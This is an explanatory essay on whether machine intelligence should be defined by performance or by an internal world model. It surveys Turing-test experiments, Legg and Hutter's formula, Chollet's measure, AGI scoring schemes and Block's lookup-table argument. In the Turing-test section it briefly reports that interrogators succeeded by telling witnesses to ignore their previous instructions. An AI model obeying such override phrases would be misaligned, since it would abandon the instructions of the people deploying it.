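# Defining machine intelligence by what a system can do or by the world model inside it

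## What is in dispute, and what do the basic terms mean?

Machine intelligence has no agreed definition, and proposals differ on whether anything inside the machine matters. A capability-based definition equates intelligence with performance on tasks, regardless of what happens inside the system. An internal-model definition requires a system to hold and use a model of its environment. The choice rarely matters for people and most familiar animals, because they cope well and also seem to have some grasp of their surroundings. It matters for trained neural networks because engineers can measure what a network achieves long before anyone understands how it does so.

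Suppose such a network controls a robot vacuum cleaner. Its makers test it in fifty flats it has never been in before, and in nearly all of them it covers the floor, avoids the stairs and returns to its charger. On a capability-based definition, only that record matters, at least for this family of tasks. A supporter of an internal-model account would ask whether some pattern of activity in the network represents the layout of the flat and the machine's place in it, or whether training has produced a large stock of reflexes (turn when the image darkens, back off after a bump) that happen to be enough in most flats. The record is compatible with either explanation, and the makers may not know which is correct, even though they can print out every number in the network.

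### Three disputes

People who argue about whether a machine is intelligent are often arguing about several things at once. They may disagree about what the word "intelligence" should mean. No measurement will settle that, since two people can agree on every fact about a robot vacuum cleaner and still differ over whether to call it intelligent. They may disagree about how much a good score reveals about what goes on inside the machine. Or they may disagree about whether engineers should build a machine with an explicit model of its surroundings or one that simply learns to act.

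Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who thinks intelligence is only performance can still favour explicit models on the ground that they improve performance. Someone who thinks a model is part of what the word means can still accept good behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings as proof that the model is there. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, do not accept that inference. They do not assume that a system with perfect accuracy has a world model, since a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. They also mention heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

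The engineering dispute is the one that attracts investment. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes world models as the latest ambition of labs pursuing artificial general intelligence, and Goldman (2026) covers the same shift for Fortune in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give arguments for both sides in *General agents contain world models*. An agent with a world model may need less data and transfer more of what it learns to new tasks, and an engineer with access to the model can apply formal planning methods to it and predict what the agent will do where safety is at stake. But accurate models of real systems are very hard to learn, and an agent that relies on a model is limited by the model's errors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its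 own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. Richens and his co-authors grant that his view has been largely supported by later agents that handle a wide range of tasks without explicit models, but they argue that such agents may have learned models anyway.

Even if Brooks were right about robots, a supporter of the internal-model account could accept all his results and still disagree with him about what "intelligence" means, concluding that his robots are useful but not intelligent.

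### What a definition is for

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition summarises how people currently use a word. Wang thinks one is easy to give for artificial intelligence but not much help, because the answer is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A working definition proposes how to use the word, and so sets the goal of a research project. The definitions in dispute here are working definitions, so the fact that some people use the word differently is not an objection to them.

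They can still be better or worse. Wang borrows four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up in 1950 before trying to define probability:

- Similarity. The definition should stay close to ordinary use. It has to apply to a normal human being, it should not make non-human intelligence impossible by fiat, and it should not be so broad that a program for sorting lists qualifies.
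- Exactness. It should draw a line or, if intelligence comes in degrees, give some guidance for determining the degree. Wang warns against leaning on words such as "mind" or "thinking", which are no clearer than the word they are supposed to explain.
- Fruitfulness. It should tell a builder which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out.
- Simplicity. A simpler concept is easier to use.

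A definition meets each of these four requirements to some degree, and the requirements conflict. Researchers tend to agree that all of them matter but disagree about how much weight to give each, so the choice of definition is a compromise and partly subjective.

Capability-based definitions look strong on exactness because a score is a number, although somebody still has to choose the tasks. Internal-model accounts arguably do better on similarity. Wang notes that people usually do not count a machine as intelligent for solving a problem by trying every possibility, even when it always gets the right answer. But these accounts are inexact until somebody says what a model is. Wang describes any agent by three sequences: what it perceives, the internal states it passes through, and what it does. A capability-based definition needs only the perceptions and the actions, while an internal-model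 account also needs a condition on the internal states, and most of the difficulty is in stating that condition.

### Observation, state, action and policy

The usual framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a recent and plain version. At each step t the environment is in some state s_t, which covers how things are in every respect that bears on what happens next. The agent receives an observation o_t, which may reveal only part of the state, and takes an action a_t. Two probability distributions then describe the environment:

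- the next state follows p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), so it depends on the present state and the action;
- the observation follows p(o_t | s_t), so it depends on the present state.

For the vacuum cleaner, the state includes the positions of the furniture and the machine, how full the dust bin is, and whether the door at the end of the corridor is open. The observation is a camera image. A hidden state is a fact about the environment that affects what happens but that the system's inputs do not show directly. Whether the door is open is a hidden state while the door is out of view.

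The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A policy is the rule that maps that history and a goal to the next action. Zhu lets the policy assign a probability to each possible action; a rule that always picks the same action in the same circumstances is a special case. The policy can ignore the past if the agent knows its environment and can see the whole state. If some of the state is hidden, or the agent does not yet know its environment, old observations remain useful. For example, a vacuum cleaner that saw the door shut a minute ago has a reason to turn round even if its current image doesn't show the door.

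A policy specifies what a system does but not how it does it. Engineers build a model-based agent with an explicit component that predicts its environment, and a model-free agent without one. Li and colleagues remark that the designers of a model-based agent decide where the model is and how the agent learns it, so it clearly has one. The term "model-free" is easier to misread because it describes only how engineers built the agent, and training may still produce something model-like inside. Richens and colleagues cite mounting evidence that this sometimes happens. Learning that the vacuum cleaner's network is model-free would therefore not settle the question about it.

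### Three senses of "world model"

In its weakest sense, a world model is a state representation, meaning an internal encoding of how things are now. The vacuum cleaner example comes from Li and colleagues, who use it to illustrate this sense. The camera turns the real room into an image, the early layers of the network turn the image into internal activity, and the later layers turn that activity into commands for the motors. The network contains a world model, in their sense, if some simple function can read the machine's position on a floor plan from the internal activity. Formally, φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where φ maps the real room directly to the floor plan with the machine's position marked, α is the camera, f₁ is the early part of the network and g is the read-out function. The read-out has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the position itself, which would tell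 us little about the network. This definition does not require the network to predict the results of its actions.

A predictive model must represent how actions change the state. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation, with error below some bound ε, of the transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. They explicitly contrast this with using the term for representations of the state alone. A machine in a flat could encode its position perfectly and still have no way to work out where a left turn would put it. With a predictive model, it could string such forecasts together and choose a route before moving.

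In the strongest sense, a world model is a causal model, which supports predictions about what happens when somebody changes one part of the world from outside. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, call such a change an intervention and write do(X = x) for forcing the variable X to take the value x. They distinguish associative questions (how likely is Y when we find that X = x?) from interventional ones (how likely is Y when we make X equal x?). Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a warning lamp that comes on whenever the battery runs low. A good predictive model correctly forecasts the states of the lamp and battery after every action the machine can take. Then a repairman rewires the lamp so that it is always on. Somebody who knows that the battery controls the lamp, and not the reverse, will expect the battery to be unaffected, but the predictive model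 need not represent this direction of influence. More generally, Richens and colleagues show that if X and Y are parts of the same state and X influences Y, almost any transition function is equally compatible with Y influencing X. They add that a transition function still encodes some causal information, as one would expect, since it describes the effects of the agent's own actions.

Researchers use the term for all of these and more, and many of them complain about it. Zhu lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and systems that generate observations and actions together. His own definition, a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, covers every sense above. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition and proposes separating models that forecast the results of actions from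 simulators that only produce realistic footage. *WorldFoundry* (2026) treats the lack of a definition as a fundamental obstacle to research. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the clearest account of the practical problem. A vision researcher may grade a world model by how good its images look and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so their reports of progress are not comparable.

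Some definitions do not fit neatly within one of the three senses. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asks for "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of particular entities. These are state representations that must also last.

### When does an internal state represent anything?

Each of these senses assumes that something inside the system stands for something outside it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, collects three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

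Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that if carrying information about something were enough to represent it, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Machine-learning researchers often talk this way, calling any internal activity of a network a representation of its input. This is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions from it about what the network understands.

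The condition on use excludes information that a network holds, even in an easily readable form, but that makes no difference to what it does. Baker and colleagues stress that reading a fact off a network shows only that the network could use it. For example, a researcher might be able to read the vacuum cleaner's position from its internal activity even though its motors respond only to the bumper.

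Harding argues that an account of what internal states mean must allow for error, because people want to explain failures as well as successes. She imagines a language model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if an internal state can mean "verb" when the word is a noun. Information alone cannot account for such errors. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for things on the right. That person's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet it is natural to say that it represents their positions wrongly.

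It is harder to say what makes an internal state wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the standard puzzle, which philosophers call the disjunction problem and associate with Jerry Fodor. In poor light, a horse triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. This could be a mistake, or the state could mean "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case it was right. A common answer appeals to what the state is for. If a brain area's function is to pick out other people, its response to a face-like electrical socket is an error, even if it reliably responds that way. Networks have something like a function, since people train them to an objective, but Harding points out that current language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and it is not obvious which objective determines what their states are for.

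Not everybody accepts the condition that misrepresentation must be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps a nearly identical condition on information and a related one on use, but drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain neither success nor failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) retains the condition and sketches how a network could satisfy it. The network behaves almost exactly like a simple circuit for checking whether two inputs are the same, but on a rare pair of different inputs it enters the internal state that normally goes with "same" and gives the wrong answer. Harding regards the three conditions as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Still, the possibility of error seems worth keeping for world models. If an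 encoding of the flat counted as correct whatever the flat was like, it would be hard to say how it was about the flat.

### The two-box task

A real flat has too many hidden facts for anyone to calculate with. The following task has one.

A ball is in one of two closed boxes, left or right, and stays there. At first, each box is equally likely to hold it. The system cannot look inside, but a sensor gives it a series of readings, each either "left" or "right". Each reading is correct 80% of the time, whichever box holds the ball and whatever the earlier readings were. At the end, the system opens one box and succeeds if the ball is there.

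In the terms above, the ball's position is the hidden state, the readings are observations, opening a box is an action, and a policy is any rule for choosing a box based on a series of readings. Because the ball never moves, predicting its next position is trivial once you know where it is now, so the only difficulty is finding that out. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a related but slightly richer task, a T-shaped maze in which an agent can go left, right or to a cue. In the two-box task, the readings arrive without any action by the agent, and no finite number of them, even if they all agree, rules out the other box.

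## How do definitions by performance work?

A referee can score a system on the two-box task by seeing only the sensor's readings and which box the system opens. Capability-based definitions put anyone who judges intelligence in roughly the same position. They differ widely in what the judge should count: successful impersonation, reward, speed of learning, rank among people, or marks on tests that psychologists wrote for people. François Chollet's definition, based on speed of learning, also requires some knowledge of what the system contained before it started.

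### Passing for human

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" Answering it from the ordinary use of the words would mean running an opinion poll, which he called absurd, so he replaced the question with a game. In its original form, a man and a woman in another room answer an interrogator's written questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and she tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

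Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the now usual version of the Turing test, with one human and one machine witness, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released their results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator held two text conversations side by side and after five minutes had to say which witness was human. The machines were three language models (GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o) and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. In one condition, the language models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In another, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

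Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the real person, to be the human 73% of the time. The rate was 56% for Llama with the persona and 23% for ELIZA. Jones and Bergen treat 50% as a pass, because interrogators would reach that rate by guessing. They later repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, and the rates were 59% for GPT-5, 56% for Llama and 17% for ELIZA (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

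Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. Interrogators were right in 64% and 62% of those games, which fails the 50% standard but meets Turing's forecast, although the result among the undergraduates alone narrowly misses that too. This drop is the experiment's most interesting result for the question of internal models, because GPT-4.5 was the same trained network in both conditions, with whatever it had learned about the world, yet its score doubled when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

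Interrogators also made little effort to learn what the machines knew. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%, and they most often cited the witness's linguistic style as the reason for their verdict. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. A more determined interrogator could learn more, since Turing's rules allow a long series of questions about balls and boxes. But the rules don't restrict how the machine arrives at its answers, and a well-known objection is that a machine could pass by only looking them up.

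### Reward across every environment

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not use humans as the yardstick. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V_μ(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1. The sum runs over every environment a computer program could generate. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more, following Occam's razor.

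Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a complex one with K = 10, weighted 1/4 and 1/1024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one gets 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. An agent that scores 0.8 in the simple environment and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one gets 0.8 × 0.25 + 1/1024, or about 0.201. The formula ranks the first agent higher, although it is useless in the complex environment. The full sum contains far more complex environments than simple ones, so the complex ones can make a difference together, but hardly any of them matters individually.

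Nobody can compute K. The length of any program that generates an environment is an upper limit on K, but to be sure that no shorter program would do, someone would have to check all the shorter ones, and some of those never finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. A cleverer method would not help, because any program that computed K for every string of bits would lead to a contradiction. With a few added lines, it could search through all strings and print one with K above a million. The whole program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would produce a string that supposedly needs more than a million.

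Researchers can therefore only approximate the definition. Legg and Joel Veness did so in 2011 by generating programs at random, running them as environments and averaging the agent's rewards. Their method generates short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone calculating K.

K also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language the programs are written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very short program. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other by means of a translator, so the values of K in two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference matters less when the strings are long and the translator is short. It matters more here because K is in an exponent, and a difference of eight bits changes a weight by a factor of 256. In a language where the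 program lengths of the two environments above are swapped, the specialist scores about 0.001 and its rival about 0.251, which reverses their ranking. Jan Leike and Hutter proved a much more general result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone can justify one choice of machine.

The formula can handle hidden states because Legg and Hutter describe an environment by the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. In the two-box task, the ball's position then appears only as a correlation between the readings. The first reading is "left" half the time, but after one "left" the next is "left" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If opening the box with the ball earns a reward of 1, an agent that always opens the left box can expect 0.5. An agent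 that follows a single reading can expect 0.8, and one that follows the majority of three can expect about 0.90.

Only those expected rewards enter the formula. The agent that follows the majority might calculate the probability that the ball is on the left, keep a running tally, or store an answer for each of the eight possible series of three readings. It earns 0.90 in every case. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, achieves the highest possible score by construction, and it does contain explicit predictions. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans accordingly. However, AIXI is uncomputable, and the formula does not require any other agent to work the same way.

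### Learning with little help

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to treating skill as intelligence. As Krakauer summarises the argument in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a system trained on enough data can become skilled without gaining any general ability to reason.

According to this argument, the same high score on a known task can have several causes. The developers may have worked out the solution and written it into the program. They may have trained the system on so many examples that almost every test case closely resembles one of them. Or the system may have worked out what to do from very little information. Developers with enough money can raise the score on any task they know in advance by adding hand-written rules and training examples, without making the system any better at tasks nobody prepared it for.

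Two robot vacuum cleaners might clean equally well in every flat where they are tested, even though one trained in ten thousand flats and the other in ten. Judged only by their results, they are equally intelligent. Chollet would call the one trained in ten flats more intelligent, provided its makers had not built more knowledge of flats into it.

He defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, with respect to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. His full formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of training. Without the averaging, each task contributes:

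(value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The last three quantities all rest on program length, as in Legg and Hutter's formula:

- Generalisation difficulty is the share of a solution to the whole task that the best solution to the training situations does not already supply. If what worked in training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero, and so is the contribution.
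- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, whether or not it manages to learn from it.

In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill, valued at 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The other has priors of 0.6 and experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or about 0.33. In practice nobody can calculate these values, because nobody can find the shortest programs they depend on, so Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as a workable substitute.

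In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) says that Chollet rejects performance altogether as the unit of measurement. This slightly overstates his position, since skill is still in the numerator and a tester establishes it by watching what the system does. But the denominator requires facts that the test results don't include. A referee who has only the results from fifty flats does not know what the vacuum cleaner's makers built into it or where they trained it. Outsiders face the same problem with a commercial language model if its developer keeps the training data secret.

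So Chollet does consider what is inside a system, but only how much of the solution was there at the start, not what form the knowledge takes. A system that learned quickly by building a model of its surroundings would score no higher than one that learned equally quickly by some other means. His definition does make it less likely that a successful system is relying on a stock of reflexes that fit only the training situations, because such reflexes are of little use where the generalisation difficulty is high. The claim that good generalisation requires a model needs a separate argument.

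### Ranking machines against people

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Legg among them, proposed a more practical scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They grade a system on its performance and on its generality. Above a level for no AI at all, the performance levels are:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
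- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least at the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

A system can reach any of these levels in a narrow field or across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman but narrow. Aguilera Briones reports that the scheme puts language models at Emerging AGI, while Krakauer reports that it puts them at Competent narrow AI. Their reports probably differ because Morris and colleagues found the chatbots of 2023 competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but only emerging at most others, and based the overall grade on the wider range. Newer models would need to be graded again, and the scheme doesn't specify exactly which tasks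 to use.

Morris and colleagues' first principle for defining AGI is to focus on capabilities, not processes. They argue that most definitions already focus on what a system can accomplish, and that doing so helps identify characteristics that may be interesting to study but are not prerequisites for AGI. Under this principle, a system does not have to think or understand in a human-like way, or be conscious or sentient, because these are matters of process. Scientists also have no agreed method for measuring consciousness or sentience.

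The point about measurement is persuasive for consciousness but less so for world models, which Morris and colleagues exclude only by implication. Researchers can look for a state representation inside a network by trying to read facts off its internal activity, then check whether the network uses what they find. These methods are imperfect, but they are far better than any available for sentience. The remaining argument, about prerequisites, is hard to separate from the definition itself. If AGI means the ability to accomplish certain things, a mechanism is a prerequisite only if those things could not be done without it. A supporter of an internal-model account would reply that this choice of meaning is what is in dispute.

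### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues specify the tasks in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test results. An AI can earn up to ten points on each of ten components, and a total of 100 means AGI.

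| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, prose, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
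| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues first reported a score of 58% for GPT-5, then revised it to 57% in December 2025. They scored only GPT-5, released in 2025, and one model from 2023, so their results are out of date as a guide to the best systems of late 2026. The scores also depend partly on the grader's judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues supply task descriptions and examples, not a fixed set of questions. They accept that different graders could arrive at different totals. The advantage of this approach is that a developer cannot raise the score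 just by training on the published examples.

The tests for "memory" and "reasoning" are behavioural, even though the words sound like claims about what is inside a system. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to looking inside when they criticise "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A language model with no lasting memory can seem to remember a project if its user pastes the whole file into the conversation each time. A model with unreliable recall can look things up with a search tool. This criticism is odd for a capability-based definition, because a workaround that always produced the right result would leave nothing to criticise. They answer that these workarounds don't always produce the right result. Pasting in old material is inefficient and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks, so better tests would expose the gap.

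World models make up a small part of the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Meta's work on them corresponds to a test of whether a system notices when a video is physically implausible. They link the start-up World Labs to a test of spatial memory, with questions such as whether the refrigerator is to your left or right when you face the kitchen window. The two tests belong to separate components, each of which includes other tests and is worth four points. A system could therefore score zero on both components and still reach 92%.

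Other questions concern hidden states more directly. In one, Mary picks up a can containing mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the test-taker must say whether she knows about the mould. To answer correctly, a person has to distinguish what is in the can from what Mary can see. A language model may do the same, or it may have learned a pattern from hundreds of similar puzzles. Rewording the question, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend when a developer may have trained on the test, would expose a model that had memorised the exact text, but not necessarily one that had learned the pattern.

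### Can strengths make up for a missing ability?

GPT-5 scores 0% for storing long-term memories, which is hard to guess from its total of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% for memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the arithmetic as well. An ordinary average allows a surplus in one ability to make up for a shortage in another, whereas in people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memory. Other kinds of average are less forgiving. Take a system with two abilities, at 90% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 50%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 30%. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then inverts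 the result, is 18%. A system with 50% in both would get 50% every time. All three belong to one family:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores for n abilities, and p sets how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, with p = −1 the harmonic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. On the scores as first reported, this lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% would add three points to the arithmetic mean but much more to the coherence-based score.

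The objection to the ordinary average is sound, but the exact replacement figures are less reliable. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. The result depends heavily on that choice. With the December scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if the floor is one millionth and about 39% if it is one per cent, and testing GPT-5 can't establish which floor is right. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on some hard reasoning benchmarks, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

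The dispute concerns how to measure progress and does not affect the definition of AGI. Every average in the family gives 100% when all ten abilities are at 100% and less otherwise, so a system that lacks any one of them does not qualify under either method.

Krakauer questions whether adding up abilities measures general intelligence. Psychologists use the term to describe how people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. He treats language models as the test-takers and finds a strong version of the same pattern. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one common factor accounts for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in humans. But later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and the models learn from overlapping collections of text. Either of these would produce correlations. The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks,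 the common factor's share falls from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 on, although the last group has only four models. Even a very strong factor would not show that one capacity inside the models produces all the scores.

Capability-based definitions can disagree about the same machine. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, a definition based on task performance could support the claim, but the ten-ability approach and Chollet's definition did not. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so others may weigh the definitions differently. The disagreement is unsurprising because one definition is based on the number of tasks a system can do, another on gaps in its profile of abilities,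 and the third on its skill divided by the help it took to acquire that skill.

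## Would a machine that only looked up its answers be intelligent?

The definitions so far differ on which performances to count. Under all of them except Chollet's, how a system produces those performances makes no difference. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it does make a difference. He described a machine that would reply as sensibly as any person yet have "the intelligence of a toaster".

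### A machine that searches a list

Block wanted to refute the best version of the behavioural definition, so he first improved it. A human judge may be gullible, as some of ELIZA's users were, or may mark down an intelligent machine for its odd style. He therefore removed the judge and supposed that somebody could define a "sensible" reply. He also replaced actual behaviour with capacity, because a person who is paralysed or playing dumb can still be intelligent. The improved definition equates intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

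In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers with an enormous grant lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep that side consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The list is finite because people can type only so many characters in an hour. The machine only searches this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the conversations that begin with that sentence and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, it picks from the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on until the hour is up.

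The argument then runs as follows:

1. For a test of any fixed length, a finite list could contain a sensible reply to everything an interrogator might type.
2. A machine that only searched this list would be able to reply sensibly whatever anybody typed, so it would pass the test.
3. That machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

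The argument depends mostly on step 3. Block's first reason for it is that if the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. But if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents. He compares the list-searcher to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

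Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its list of replies, because its processing would be just as elementary. He admits that he cannot say what richer kind of processing intelligence requires. He thinks he needs only one clear case where it is missing, and he is happy to call Martians intelligent even if their minds turn out to work very differently from ours. His argument therefore gives only limited support to an internal-model account. If it succeeds, it shows that intelligence depends on something inside the system, but not that this must be a model of the world.

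### How large would the table be?

A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible 100-word conversations, most of them nonsense. Block's rough estimate excludes the nonsense but is much larger because it covers an hour's conversation. He assumes 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones, which gives 10^1500 strings. Choi (2026) calculates in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that a table covering 100-word conversations in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10^400 entries and about 10^403 bits, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms.

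The two-box task allows the same comparison with a table small enough for anyone to build. Twenty readings can form 2^20 = 1,048,576 different series, so the table needs that many rows, each with the answer "left" or "right". At one bit per answer, the answers take up 128 kilobytes. Another system stores no answers and keeps only one whole number, which starts at zero, goes up by one for each "left" and down by one for each "right". At the end it opens the right box if the number is negative and the left box otherwise. If the table's answers follow the same rule, the two systems open the same box after every possible series of readings, so a referee who sees only the readings and choices can't tell them apart. Both find the ball about 99.8% of the time.

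When a twenty-first reading arrives, the counter carries on as before, but someone has to add another 1,048,576 rows to the table. For 300 readings, the table would need about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the counter's number would still fit into ten bits. The counter can be this small because it ignores the order of the readings. After twenty readings it can hold only 21 different totals, while the table has over a million rows. Few people would call either system intelligent, but they show how much two mechanisms can differ while producing identical behaviour.

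### Which replies save the definition?

The most common objection is that nobody could ever build Block's table. Block answers that the table only has to be logically possible. If a definition is supposed to state what intelligence is, one possible case of sensible conversation without intelligence refutes it, even if the table would be too large to build. He adds that physics, not psychology, prevents the table from being built. Matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, and there the whole table could fit inside a head while human minds worked exactly as they do here.

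How serious this problem is depends on the definition's purpose. A working definition, in Wang's sense, is meant to guide research, and a researcher might accept a counterexample that nobody will ever encounter. Block considers something like this defence and replies that no one had given a reason to expect the behavioural definition to be fruitful. That complaint was fairer in 1981 than it is now, when performance tests guide so much of the field. Still, a researcher who uses this defence concedes that the definition misclassifies a possible machine.

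The size of the table matters much more for tests. If a real machine holds a long conversation on subjects the interrogator chooses, it isn't searching a complete list, because no such list exists. But it might still use a crude method. Block points out that people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine could match them without perfect answers. He suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's.

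Another proposed way to defeat the table is to drop the fixed time limit. Choi observes that there are infinitely many questions in arithmetic, so a finite rulebook that answers them all must contain a method of calculation. This is true, but an interrogator can ask only a finite number of questions in an hour, and no person could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. One could say that people would keep going if they had unlimited memory and never grew tired or bored, but Block replies that this describes mechanisms inside people, which a purely behavioural definition was supposed to leave out.

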